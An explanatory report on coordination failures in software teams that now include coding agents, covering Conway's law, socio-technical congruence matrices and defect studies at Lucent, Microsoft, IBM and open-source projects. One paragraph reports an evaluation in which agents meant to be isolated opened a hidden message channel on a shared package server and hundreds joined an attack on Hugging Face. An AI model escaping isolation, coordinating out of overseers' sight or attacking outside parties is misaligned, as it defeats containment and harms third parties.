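# Coordination failures when AI agents join human software teams

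## How software teams coordinate, and how agents take part

Coordination in software development is the work of making code written by different people fit together. When it fails, each piece may do exactly what its author intended, but the program still breaks because those people made different assumptions about how the pieces connect. Teams try to prevent this by talking, by dividing the program so that people need to talk less, and by reviewing one another's changes. Since 2025, a fast-growing share of those changes has come from coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps by reading files, editing code and running tests. These agents usually have access to the code but often lack the team's conversations about it, where much of the coordination happens.

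### One small feature

Suppose two developers are building a way for a public library's readers to renew loans online. Ruth writes the function that works out the new due date, and Karel writes the web page that shows it.

They keep their code in a repository, a folder whose history is recorded by the version control program Git. When Ruth has changes worth saving, she records a commit, which the software developer Willison (2026) describes as a timestamped bundle of changes to one or more files, with a message about the changes and the name of whoever made them. She also writes tests, short programs that run her function on known cases and compare the result with the right answer. For a book due on 1 March and renewed for three weeks, the function should return 22 March.

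Once the function works, Ruth opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can inspect and discuss before it enters the project. A server runs the tests. In code review, Karel reads the changes and comments on them. When he approves, Ruth merges the pull request, using Git to combine her changes with the main version of the program, which everyone else builds on. Karel's page later goes through the same steps.

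*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) lists five functions of the pull request: it groups changes for testing and merging, lets reviewers inspect them, records the reasons for them, records who proposed and who approved them, and gives outsiders without write access a way to contribute. All five concern a change that somebody has already written, so a developer can't use them to learn what a teammate is planning for next week.

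That matters because Karel's page calls Ruth's function and prints the date it returns. The two pieces of code have a dependency, meaning that a change to one may require a change to the other. They rely on an agreement, called the interface, that the page hands over a loan and gets back a date. A month later the librarians ask for a new rule that nobody can renew a book another reader has reserved. Ruth changes her function so that it returns no date in this case, adds a test, and merges the change. Every test passes, but Karel's page has always received a date, and it now shows the reader a blank space or crashes.

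One sentence from Ruth ("it can come back empty now") would have prevented the fault. Researchers call this need to communicate a coordination requirement. A team's socio-technical congruence is the share of its coordination requirements that it meets.

### Fewer conversations, and the ones that remain

Two people can coordinate with little effort, but the effort can grow faster than the team. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained why in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone on a team of *n* people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Each person has *n* − 1 colleagues, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. Three people make 3 pairs and ten people make 45, so a team a little over three times as large has fifteen times as many pairs. This is part of the reasoning behind Brooks's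 rule that adding people to a late project makes it later. The formula gives the maximum, since on most teams many pairs have nothing to coordinate.

Measurements from industry support this. *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination* (Herbsleb, 2016) reviews studies at the telephone equipment maker Lucent, where work with participants at more than one site took about 2.5 times as long as work at a single site. Work across sites involved more people, and the number of people strongly predicted how long it took. The size of the change and the number of files it touched did not explain the gap, and, to the researchers' surprise, distance had no direct effect. The data are observational, so hard problems may both attract more people and take longer, whatever their size. But the interviews suggested a mechanism: developers at one site did not know who at the other had the right expertise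 or the time, so a task could go to the wrong person first and then to somebody else.

David Parnas had already proposed a way for programmers to need fewer conversations. His 1972 paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* divides a small program that builds an alphabetical index in two different ways. In the first, each module performs one processing step, such as reading the lines, rotating them, sorting them, or printing them. All the modules depend on how the lines are stored in memory, so a programmer who changes the storage format has to change every module. In the second, each module hides a design decision. Only one module contains the storage format, and the others get text by calling its functions, so a programmer who changes the format has to change only that module. If the library's software is divided this way, Ruth can move the loan records to a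 different database without telling Karel, as long as her function still takes a loan and returns a date.

In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structures, a claim now known as Conway's law. He reasoned that two modules can work together only if their designers have agreed on an interface, which requires them to communicate, so the links in the program tend to follow the links between people. His best-known illustration is an organisation that assigned five people to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) for the language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three. This is an anecdote, not a test, but it illustrates the risk that a program's boundaries may reflect how people were grouped more than what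 the program needed.

In 1975, Brooks was not convinced by Parnas's case for hiding the inside of every module. He wrote that this works if the interfaces are complete and precise, but that depending on perfect interfaces is a recipe for disaster. Twenty years later he conceded that Parnas had been right about information hiding, though his objection still identifies a limit of the method. Parnas's modules protect against changes that the designer foresaw and hid. The library's new rule was not such a change, because it altered what callers could rely on the function to do. A product group at Lucent had the same problem on a larger scale. It kept the core of a product at a central site and had teams near important customers adapt it. Herbsleb reports that the core developers tended to make changes with little regard for the custom versions, and that the outlying teams struggled to get their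 attention.

Other features can't be confined to a single module. If the library decides to log every time a member of staff looks at a reader's record, the loan desk, the web page, the reminder letters and the statistics all have to change in compatible ways. No division of the program avoids this, because a division that suits this feature will cut across the next one. Teams therefore always need to talk, and much of that talk is unscheduled. In the Lucent projects, the trouble became obvious at integration, when teams joined their parts. Herbsleb traces it to people not knowing who knew what, who was responsible for what and who was doing what, and to the near absence of the casual conversation in which such things come up. Knowing these things is a large part of tacit team knowledge, which is what members of a team know and act on but have not written down.

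### Three ways an agent takes part

What an agent can see of all this, and whom it can ask, depends on how it joins the work.

Often a developer starts an agent on a task and submits the result under his or her own name. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, calls this developer the launcher and notes that OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code all open pull requests through the launcher's account. Willison works this way. Most changes to his projects now arrive as pull requests that Claude Code or Codex has opened for him, and he revises each one until the feature is complete, then merges it. Suppose Karel has an agent build the renewal page. The agent can read Ruth's function, her tests and the history of both, and it can run the page to check that it works. It can ask Karel about anything unclear, but its questions reach Ruth only if Karel passes them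 on or has connected the agent to the team's chat. If Ruth mentioned last week that the rule about reserved books was coming, the agent will allow for it only if Karel mentions it. When Ruth reviews the page, she sees a pull request from Karel.

Other agents, such as GitHub's Copilot agent and Cognition's Devin, open pull requests from their own bot accounts. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a study of such pull requests, treats both agents as autonomous. It reports that a maintainer assigns Copilot an issue, which is a written request or bug report on the project's page, while Devin takes tasks through the chat program Slack or a web page and can explore the code by itself.

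An agent of this kind works from the written issue instead of a conversation. It sees the issue, the repository and whatever reviewers write under its pull request. It can ask questions in the same thread, where anyone may answer but nobody has to. An issue that reads "add a renewal page" leaves out the reserved books, just as Karel might. The agent's account does help Ruth, because she can tell at once that an agent wrote the page and that it was not in the room when she announced the rule.

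In the third arrangement, several agents work on parts of one task. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reports that GitHub's Copilot app now runs agent work across several repositories in parallel sessions. Typically a person or a coordinating agent splits the task, and each agent works on its part in a separate copy of the code. It sees its own instructions and the code as it stood at the start, but not the other agents' unfinished edits. If one agent builds the due-date function while another builds the page, they are connected only through whoever split the task. Some systems add a channel for messages between agents. Brooks's arithmetic then applies again, since ten agents make 45 pairs, just as ten people do.

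Such channels can also appear where nobody planned them. Russo describes an internal OpenAI evaluation from July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents were meant to work in isolation but found they could leave messages for one another on a shared server for software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. An automated scorer was judging each agent on its own task. This was a security test with reduced safeguards, so the conditions were very different from ordinary software work, but agents in an ordinary repository also share infrastructure.

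The three arrangements overlap in practice. One person may run five agents side by side and submit the combined result under one name, and the public record then shows one pull request from one person.

### The scale, and the record of it

GitHub, the largest site for hosting repositories, reports on its own activity each year in GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026). According to the 2026 edition, 110 million pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft (cited in Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). That was more than 40% of all pull requests on the site, up from 17% in March. GitHub calls the figure a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects.

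Some sources still cite a much lower figure, 17 million a month. Treude and Baltes date it to June 2026, based on a news article, but a GitHub executive told Turing Post that it was the count for March, and the podcast AI & I also gives March. Later data support the March date, since September's count was about six times March's, which puts March at roughly 18 million.

These are counts of first drafts, which a person may have rewritten afterwards, and they don't measure the quality of the changes. Rojas also reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. This is weak evidence about coordination because files are not modules, but a change that spans several files has more places to conflict with somebody else's work.

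Researchers often study what happens to such pull requests using *AIDev*, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) assembled from public GitHub repositories. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) across 116,211 repositories and involves 72,189 developers. A curated subset adds comments, reviews, commits and related issues for 33,596 of these pull requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. Li, Zhang and Hassan identified agents by their bot accounts, labels attached by their platforms, or traces in the commits. If the person who launched an agent submits its work without any of these signs, the work goes unrecognised and can be counted as human in a comparison.

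The curated subset's main weakness is now its age, as it covers 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025. At the September 2026 rate, agents on GitHub start as many pull requests in about six hours as all of AIDev contains. The mix of agents has changed too. Codex accounts for 21,799 of the curated pull requests and Claude Code for 459, but Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), a tracker of agent-marked pull requests on public GitHub, shows Claude Code far ahead of Codex in late October 2026. Error rates and merge rates from AIDev therefore describe the models of early 2025, and mostly one product, Codex. The data also provide little evidence about agents working alongside one another. Russo found that 8.3% of the curated repositories had received pull requests from two or more of the five agents.

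Collecting the same data again would fix only part of this problem. Treude and Baltes point out that some developers now review changes in their conversations with an agent, which leaves no comments on the pull request, so researchers who look for comments will count the change as unreviewed. Some projects no longer use pull requests. The company Zed turned them off in the repository of Delta, its tool for working with agents, where 33 people had committed 570 changes by 16 September 2026.

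## Measuring the gap between needed and actual coordination

The fault in the library's renewal page is easy to explain because it involved two people and one date. In a project with a hundred developers, nobody can list all the conversations that ought to take place. In 2006 Marcelo Cataldo, James Herbsleb and their colleagues began publishing a way to estimate that list from records many software companies already keep, and to compare it with the coordination that took place. The team gets a score, called socio-technical congruence, from 0 (none of the needed coordination took place) to 1 (all of it did).

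### Decisions that limit one another

Herbsleb treats a software project as a large set of decisions that limit one another. Each decision is a variable with a finite list of possible values, and each constraint rules out some combinations of values. The developers finish the project when they have given every variable a value without breaking a constraint. This is hard because different people make the decisions, and each person knows only some of the constraints. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a distributed constraint satisfaction problem.

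Ruth and Karel's case involved only two decisions: whether her function may return no date, and whether his page can handle an empty answer. The program breaks in only one of the four combinations, when her function may return no date and his page can't handle an empty answer. Ruth created that combination when she added the rule about reserved books.

Herbsleb took the underlying idea from Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who compared ways of navigating at sea. Naval officers with modern equipment and Pacific islanders with almost none navigate very differently, but the same geometry constrains both. Similarly, a software team may coordinate through meetings or chat, but the constraints in the code are the same either way. The method therefore estimates the need for coordination separately from how the team coordinates.

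Developers on a real project make too many decisions each day to write them all down. Herbsleb therefore treats each source file as a group of decisions and uses the project's history to estimate which groups constrain one another.

### From edits to a score

The calculation uses four matrices, which are tables of numbers. In an invented example, Ana edits a company's billing file, Ben edits its tax file, and a coding agent that Ana launched edits its invoices file.

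The assignment matrix, TA, has a row for each contributor and a column for each file. Each entry is the number of times that contributor changed that file.

| TA | Billing | Tax | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The dependency matrix, TD, has a row and a column for each file. Each entry off the diagonal is the number of times two files changed in the same piece of work, and each entry on the diagonal is the number of times one file changed. Files that have changed together have a logical dependency. In this company, billing and tax changed together 4 times, tax and invoices 6 times, and billing and invoices never.

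| TD | Billing | Tax | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Tax | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Invoices | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Multiplying these gives the coordination requirements matrix, CR, which has a row and a column for each contributor:

CR = TA × TD × TAᵀ

TAᵀ is the transpose of TA, meaning the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The first multiplication connects people to files they may never have opened. Ana changed billing 3 times, and billing changed together with tax 4 times, so her entry for tax is 3 × 4 = 12. The second multiplication leads from those files back to the people who edit them. Ben changed tax twice, so the entry for Ana and Ben is 12 × 2 = 24. By the same route, the entry for Ben and the agent is 2 × 6 × 5 = 60, and the entry for Ana and the agent is 3 × 0 × 5 = 0. (If Ana and Ben had both edited the billing file, the 10 on the diagonal of TD would have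 added to their entry, since people who change the same file also need to coordinate.)

The last matrix, CA, records actual coordination. It has the same rows and columns as CR, with a 1 where two contributors coordinated in some way and a 0 where they did not. Ana talks to Ben and exchanges messages with the agent, but Ben and the agent never communicate with each other.

| Pair | CR | CA | Outcome |
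|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 24 | 1 | requirement met |
| Ben and the agent | 60 | 0 | requirement not met |
| Ana and the agent | 0 | 1 | no requirement |

Congruence is the number of pairs that are non-zero in both CR and CA, divided by the number that are non-zero in CR. Here it is 1/2, or 2/4 if counted from the full matrices, which list every pair twice. The calculation leaves out the diagonal because nobody has to coordinate with themselves. Ben and the agent have a coordination gap, which is a coordination requirement that no actual coordination meets. Ana's messages to the agent do not raise the score, because nothing in the history connects billing with invoices. Passing on what Ben had told her might well prevent a fault, but the formula does not count messages relayed through a third person.

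Now suppose the repository records the agent's changes under Ana's name. Her row in TA becomes 3, 0, 5, and the agent has no row. The only remaining pair is Ana and Ben, whose entry in CR is 3 × 4 × 2 + 5 × 6 × 2 = 84. Ana and Ben talk, so congruence is 1. The gap has disappeared from the data, although communication hasn't changed. The 60 that belonged to Ben and the agent is now part of the entry for Ana and Ben, who already counted as coordinated. A score of 1 would be fair if Ana had followed the agent's work closely and discussed the invoices with Ben, but badly wrong if she had only checked that the tests passed.

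A shared bot account can cause the same error. If ten sessions of one agent submit work through one account, they share a row, and any coordination requirement between two of them falls on the diagonal, which the formula ignores. Anyone applying the measure to a team with agents has to first decide what counts as a contributor, and that choice can change the score more than any change in how the team works.

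### What happened at two companies

*Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) used data from two large projects at different companies to test whether congruence is associated with fewer defects and faster work.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Product | data storage system | embedded software for cars |
| Period | 39 months | 65 months |
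| Developers | 114, in 8 teams | 380, in 37 teams |
| Sites | 3, in North America | 8, in Europe and India |
| Code | about 5 million lines | about 7 million lines |
| Components | 27 | 562 |
| Completed work items | 8,257 | 4,170 |

Project A covered the first four releases of a new product from a company that was 21 months old when the data began. Project B had an established product and well-defined processes. In both, each component of the program belonged to a single team. Both companies linked each work item, which could be a defect to fix, an improvement or a new feature, to the changes that developers made for it. A key assumption of the calculation, according to Cataldo and Herbsleb, is that the records show which files changed for a work item and who changed them. When an agent works under Ana's name, the records don't correctly show who made the changes.

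They calculated up to four kinds of congruence, each with its own version of CA. Structural congruence counts two developers as coordinated if they belong to the same formal team, and geographical congruence if they work at the same location. Both measure whether two people had an easy opportunity to talk, at a team meeting or in a corridor, not whether they actually talked. If a program were perfectly modular, every coordination requirement would fall within a single team and structural congruence would be 1.

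The other two kinds come closer to actual conversation, and only project A had the data for them. One counts a pair of developers as coordinated if both commented on the same work item. The other uses logs from IRC, the company's text chat. Three raters who did not know the research questions read the logs from the period of each work item and marked a pair as coordinated if the two had mentioned the item or its problem in conversation. For the tenth of the items that all three rated, 98.2% of the networks they drew were identical. Project B did not allow instant messaging, and Cataldo and Herbsleb could not collect the telephone calls and email that its sites used.

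To study defects, the researchers checked whether anyone had changed each source file to fix one. In project A they counted defects reported after a release. Such defects were rare in project B, where a serious one could mean recalling cars, so there they counted defects found during integration and system testing. They also included files that nobody had changed during a release but that later turned out to contain a defect, since leaving them out would have biased the sample. Congruence is measured for each work item, so they gave each file the median score of the work items that involved changing it.

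Large files that change often tend to have more defects, however well developers coordinate. Cataldo and Herbsleb therefore used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a file has a defect from several factors at once. The estimate is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is a weighted sum of the congruence measures and the control variables. The controls were the file's length, the average number of lines changed in it, its number of logical dependencies, how tightly those dependencies cluster, and the number of people that the busiest developer who had changed the file needed to coordinate with. The regression finds the weights that best fit the data, and each weight shows how the estimate changes with one factor while the others stay fixed.

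In project A, an increase in structural congruence from the lowest observed value, 0.156, to the highest, 0.421, was associated with an 18.6% lower estimated probability of failure. In project B, an increase from 0.009 to 0.891 was associated with a 7.6% lower probability. These reductions are relative, so 18.6% would lower a file's probability of failure from 0.50 to about 0.41. Geographical congruence was also significantly associated with fewer defects in project B, but not in project A. When the regression for project A included all four kinds of congruence, congruence through comments and through chat also had significant associations, which suggests that they measure something that team membership does not.

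In project A, the company had divided the program into components, with one team for each. Yet even for the file with the highest score, well over half the coordination requirements in a typical work item were between teams.

The association was also much steeper in project A. Averaged over the observed range, it was about 7% for each tenth of a point of congruence, compared with less than 1% in project B. Cataldo and Herbsleb suggest that congruence helps more when a product and its processes are immature. That is plausible, but the projects counted different kinds of defects, and the newer product also had the looser processes, so comparing the two projects can't separate the effect of an immature product from that of immature processes.

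Some measures of how dependencies were arranged in the code were far more strongly associated with defects than congruence was. One of them, clustering, is how much the files that change together with a given file also change with one another. Moving from the lowest to the highest clustering was associated with a 71.6% lower probability of failure in project A (from 0.88 to 0.25) and a 90.4% lower one in project B. These are all associations, and later work, including *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021), has found no effect of congruence on defects.

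### Faster work, and which dependencies count

The results for speed were more uniform. Cataldo and Herbsleb counted the days each work item was assigned to a developer, and controlled for the number of files changed, the team's workload, whether the work crossed sites, and the developers' experience with the files and with each other. Higher structural and geographical congruence was associated with shorter times in both projects. Adding the congruence measures to the model improved adjusted R², which measures how much of the variation a model explains, by 6% in project A and 14% in project B. Each kind of congruence alone had a fairly small association with time, smaller than that of experience or distance. Together, they were the second most important factor in reducing time in project A and the third in project B, behind experience.

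*Socio-Technical Coordination* (2014), Herbsleb's keynote slides, shows how the four kinds of congruence compare in the original 2006 analysis. In a sample of 809 work items, the coefficients were −0.526 for structural congruence, −0.317 for geographical congruence, −0.196 for chat and −0.189 for comments, where a negative number means a shorter time. All four scores run from 0 to 1, so the comparison is reasonable. Structural congruence, which means being on the same team, had the largest coefficient. That could be because teammates talk a lot in ways that leave no record, or because work that fits inside one team is easier in ways the controls did not capture.

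All these results depend on how TD identifies dependencies. One way is to read the code and note where one file calls a function in another or uses its data. Cataldo, Herbsleb and Kathleen Carley compared these dependencies with logical dependencies in 2008, and found that the logical ones were much better at predicting who needed to coordinate. Cataldo and Herbsleb think this is because logical dependencies capture relations of meaning that calls do not show. Suppose one program writes renewal dates to a database and another prints reminder letters from it. Neither calls the other, but anyone who changes the date format will have to change both, and the history will show that they changed together.

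In *Software Dependencies, Work Dependencies, and Their Impact on Failures*, Cataldo, Mockus and colleagues (2009) found a similar order for defects. Their data covered eight years of work by 154 developers. Every kind of dependency they examined was associated with more faults, but logical dependencies explained most of the variation. Dependencies in the flow of work between people came next, ahead of those visible in the code's calls and data. A map of which functions call which would therefore leave out the dependencies most strongly linked to faults in these projects, though an agent could find many of them by searching the repository's history.

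### Requirements that move

The two projects give little support for calculating a team's coordination requirements once and arranging its meetings to match. In an average month, a developer in project A had coordination requirements with about 27 people, of whom 2.9 were new since the month before. In project B, whose company had the more settled product, the figures were about 26 and 5.3, so about a fifth of the people were new each month.

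The averages also hide bursts, with new requirements making up more than 30% of the total in some months. In project A, these bursts coincided with work on core features, when the average work item touched 3.1 components instead of 1.78. Cataldo and Herbsleb looked for a similar cause in project B but did not find one. Many of the new requirements crossed team boundaries. Of these, 18.2% in project A and 15.1% in project B were between people who had not needed to coordinate in the previous three months.

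Structural congruence fell over time in both projects as dependencies formed between components that had started out more separate, so the division into teams matched the program less well. Geographical congruence stayed roughly level, and in project B it stayed low.

In project A, the 18 people who made half of all the modifications worked across team boundaries more than others did, which lowered their structural congruence. Over time, though, they became good at reaching the right colleagues through chat and comments. The other developers used the same tools but never reached high congruence with them. Cataldo and Herbsleb conclude that top contributors' performance has a substantial social component and also depends on ability and experience. The data do not show whether good coordination made these people productive or whether their central position led others to seek them out. Either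 way, they had learned whom to ask, and an agent that starts each task with only the repository and a written request has to find that out again every time.

### Where the score goes wrong

A score of 1 means that every pair that needed to coordinate had some contact, but not that they discussed the right thing. Ruth could send Karel forty messages about the colours of the renewal page without mentioning the empty date, and the pair would count as coordinated. For structural congruence, belonging to the same team is enough, even if they send no messages. In the measure based on comments, two people count if both commented on the work item, whether or not either replied to the other. An agent that posted an automatic summary on every work item would score high on that measure even if nobody read the summaries.

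*Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence* (2008) points out that the original formula also treats all links as equal, ignoring how much communication a pair needs and how often the two communicate. Later versions add weights. In the invented example, the unmet requirement between Ben and the agent is 60, and the met one between Ana and Ben is 24. If each pair counted in proportion to its entry in CR, the score would be 24/84, or about 0.29, instead of 0.5. The weighted score describes Ana's team better, but it still doesn't measure what anyone understood.

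A measure that counts only conversations can also show a gap where none exists, because people can coordinate without talking. For example, developers who read the same specification may already agree about an interface. Herbsleb acknowledges that the studies did not examine shared documents, offline communication or previous experience working together.

Programmers can also coordinate through the code. *Coordination without discussion* (Bolici, Howison and Crowston, 2009) examined 103 tasks from two open-source projects, Fire and Gaim, whose volunteers worked remotely and left most of their discussion in public archives. One person wrote all the code in 83 of the tasks. More than one person wrote code in the other 20, where the need to coordinate should have been clearest, but the researchers found discussion between the programmers in only 6. In one of the remaining 14, two developers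 changed the code 31 times in 25 days to build a file transfer feature, with no recorded conversation. In another, a developer posted a fix for two bugs, and a few days later somebody else posted a better one with the comment "This looks much better".

Bolici and colleagues explain this by stigmergy, a term from biology for coordination through traces left in a shared environment. Ants do it with scent, and programmers may do it by reading each other's changes and building on them. The developers may also have talked privately, since Fire and Gaim were both instant messaging programs, and the archives contain neither their instant messages nor their private emails. The researchers found few references to such conversations, which makes it less likely that they account for all 14 cases. The researchers also had no count of defects, so they could not show that the silent coordination worked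 well.

This matters a lot for agents, which do much of their work by reading traces. If the agent in the invented example had read Ben's tax code, tests and commit messages before it touched the invoices, it might have respected every constraint Ben cared about, yet the score would still be 1/2. But the agent could not read what Ben had not yet written, such as a plan to change the tax rounding next week. A fair value for CA would depend on what the agent read and whether it included the important facts, and neither appears in a record of who talked to whom.

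The hardest dependencies to count are those that have not yet appeared in the change history. TD contains only past changes, so a new file has no logical dependencies. When Karel first finished his renewal page, it had never changed together with Ruth's function, so the entry for the two files was 0 and the matrices contained no requirement for Ruth and Karel to coordinate over them. The gap that broke the page would not have lowered the team's score. A list of calls would have included this dependency from the start, because the page calls the function, even though calls were the weaker predictor in the older projects that Cataldo and his colleagues studied.

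Change history can also overstate the need for coordination. If somebody updates the copyright notice in every file in one change, every pair of files gains a shared change, and the matrices show requirements between people who don't need to coordinate. An agent that tidies twenty unrelated files in one pull request creates 190 such pairs. When an agent writes a new module in an afternoon, every entry for that code starts at zero.

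## Whether the gap causes defects

A score that misses some gaps and reports others that don't exist can still be useful if it identifies code that is likely to break. Cataldo and Herbsleb's results suggest that such a score can do this, but they studied only two projects, which is too few to settle the matter. Other researchers have looked for a link between coordination and defects at Microsoft, at IBM and in dozens of open-source projects. They agree that code worked on by many people tends to have more faults, but they disagree about whether faults also depend on how well conversations match dependencies.

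### Organisation and ownership at Microsoft

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tested whether facts about the people who worked on a piece of code could predict its failures. They studied Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code in 3,404 binaries (compiled files such as programs, shared libraries and drivers).

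They gave each binary eight scores, using version control records and Microsoft's staff database. Three count the engineers who had edited the code, the engineers who had edited it and since left, and the edits. The other five describe how widely the work was spread across the company. One of these finds the lowest-level manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits. For example, if one junior manager's staff made 190 of a binary's 250 edits (76%), the binary would have an owner close to the code. Another counts the large divisions that each made more than 10% of the edits.

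The researchers used all eight scores in a logistic regression to classify each binary as failure-prone or not, with failure-proneness determined by failures in the first six months after release. They compared this model with five others built from more traditional measures. In the table, precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

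| Model built from | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Code churn (how much and how often the code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |

The organisational model ranked first on both measures. It also performed well when the researchers repeatedly fitted it to a random two thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest. Over 50 repetitions, precision averaged 87% and recall 84%.

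These results don't isolate coordination, though. The number of edits is both one of the eight organisational scores and part of the churn model. Nagappan and colleagues compared the models without combining them, so the table can't show how much organisation matters when two binaries are equally large, complex and frequently changed. They also didn't measure whether engineers talked to each other, relying instead on Brooks's reasoning that more engineers need more conversations. An average of 31 engineers worked on each binary that had shipped in an earlier version of Windows, which makes 465 possible pairs. Only 2 of the 31 had worked on the same binary in Windows Server 2003, so inexperience could also explain some of the failures.

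*Don’t Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) examined whether ownership of a binary was related to its defects in Windows Vista and Windows 7. A binary's ownership is the largest share of its changes made by any one contributor, and a minor contributor is anyone who made less than 5% of them. If Ana makes 60 of 100 changes, Ben makes 30 and five other people make 2 each, ownership is 60% and there are five minor contributors. In both versions of Windows, ownership and the number of minor contributors were related to faults before release and failures after it.

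In *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015) summarise the finding that modules with more minor contributors had more bugs. The result held when the threshold for counting someone as a minor contributor was set anywhere between 2% and 10%. Adding ownership also improved a regression that already included ordinary measures such as size and complexity, which the 2008 study had not tested.

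There are at least two possible explanations. The 2011 paper suggests on its opening page, reproduced in Bacchelli's lecture slides *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, that code without a clear point of contact suffers from communication breakdowns and inconsistent interfaces. Foucault and colleagues point instead to minor contributors' weaker knowledge of the code. Somebody who doesn't understand a module can break it even if no one else's work is involved. A coding agent that makes one change to a busy module is a minor contributor under the 5% rule, but it may have read much more of the module first than a person making one change would.

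Other studies also found the association, though it was less useful outside Microsoft. *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) found it in individual files and directories of Office, Office365, Exchange and Windows. Predictions of which files had at least one bug, based on ownership measures alone, had a median precision of 74% but a median recall of only 38%, so they missed most files with bugs. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found an association of varying strength in Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the web browser Firefox.

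Foucault and colleagues examined seven open-source projects, including Rails and jQuery. Ownership was related to bugs there too, but it mattered less than the number of lines, recent changes or developers. Their earlier study of seven open-source Java projects found no significant correlation between ownership and bugs.

### Builds at IBM

Ownership describes only who changed the code, so a team could have many minor contributors who all talk to the right people. Kwan, Schröter and Damian (2011) tested congruence itself in *Does Socio-Technical Congruence Have an Effect on Software Build Success?*. They studied the team behind IBM's Rational Team Concert, a tool for running software projects. The team had 151 developers at seven active sites. Kwan (2011) describes the analysis in detail in *The Study of Socio-technical Coordination Using A Socio-technical Congruence Model*.

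The researchers measured whether each build succeeded. In a build, a server compiles the current code into a program and runs its tests. They identified coordination requirements much as Cataldo and Herbsleb did, and counted two developers as coordinated if both commented on the same work item between the previous build and the current one. On average, developers met about a third of their coordination requirements. Of the 191 builds, 131 succeeded and 60 failed.

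When Kwan treated all the builds alike, congruence had no clear association with success. A relationship appeared only when the regression could differ by type of build and by date, and its direction depended on the type:

- In the 122 continuous builds, which combined one site's latest changes with stable code from the others, higher congruence went with more success.
- In the 14 integration builds, which joined the latest code from every site, higher congruence generally went with less success.
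- For the 55 nightly builds, the estimate was too imprecise to show a direction.

The coefficient for continuous builds was 6.3. The model adds −9.2 for integration builds, which gives −2.9 at the average date. The association became less favourable for both types of build as the project aged. With only 14 integration builds and 19 variables in the model, a few unusual builds could have produced the reversal in sign.

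Even so, the reversal has a plausible explanation. Integration builds were complex, and the team often expected them to break. Kwan notes that people communicate when problems arise, so a difficult build might generate many comments and still fail. Kwan also measured the size of each gap by comparing how strongly two people's work was connected with how much they commented together. Builds with larger gaps succeeded more often, the opposite of what Kwan had predicted. This result fits the same explanation, since developers may have little to comment on when the work goes smoothly.

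The number of people who contributed changes to a build was more consistently associated with whether the build succeeded. In a model that controlled for factors such as the number of files, the estimated probability of success dropped with more than 15 contributors and fell below 10% with more than 30.

### Twenty-five open-source projects

Mauerer and colleagues ran a much larger test on 25 open-source projects, including Spark, Hadoop and Subversion, several with more than ten years of records. They counted two small patterns in the network of developers and files instead of calculating one score for a team. In a triangle, two developers change the same file. In a square, each developer changes a different file, and the two files depend on each other. Either pattern is a match if the developers communicated and a mismatch if they did not.

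Each file gets a score based on the patterns it belongs to. If *M* is the number of matches and *A* the number of mismatches, the score is

*r* = 2(*A* − *M*)/(*A* + *M*)

A file with 30 matches and 10 mismatches scores 2 × (10 − 30)/40 = −1. Scores range from −2, when the developers communicated in every pattern, to 2, when they never did. The score is close to congruence on a reversed scale, since a matching share of 0.75 becomes −1. But it counts patterns around a file, so two people who share many files are counted many times.

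To check that the patterns were not due to chance, the researchers repeatedly rewired each network at random, keeping each developer's and file's number of links the same. The real counts differed from the random ones in almost every case. They then split each project's history into three-month periods and tested whether the scores were related to bugs per line of code or to churn, the number of lines changed. They tried three ways of identifying dependencies and controlled for factors such as each file's length and number of developers.

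The study found no meaningful relationship between congruence and software quality. Congruence rarely contributed more than 10% of the combined size of all the regression coefficients, and often less than 5%. The same kind of match was associated with fewer bugs in one period and more in another. Comparing communication in one period with quality in the next, or quality in one period with communication in the next, did not change the result. In the detailed models of bugs per line, only the file's length and the number of developers mattered consistently.

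The data don't support advice as broad as that of Mauerer and colleagues, who conclude that managers of large projects should put effort into things like automated testing rather than spend much time improving communication structures to reduce bugs. In HBase, one of the 25 projects, the median score was 2.0, which means no recorded communication in any of a file's patterns. With so many files at the end of the scale, there was less variation for the regression to analyze. HBase's developers built a working database, so they probably coordinated in ways that the score does not count. The researchers did not find it plausible that developers relied heavily on private channels, but they acknowledge that ignoring the content of discussions may hide important details.

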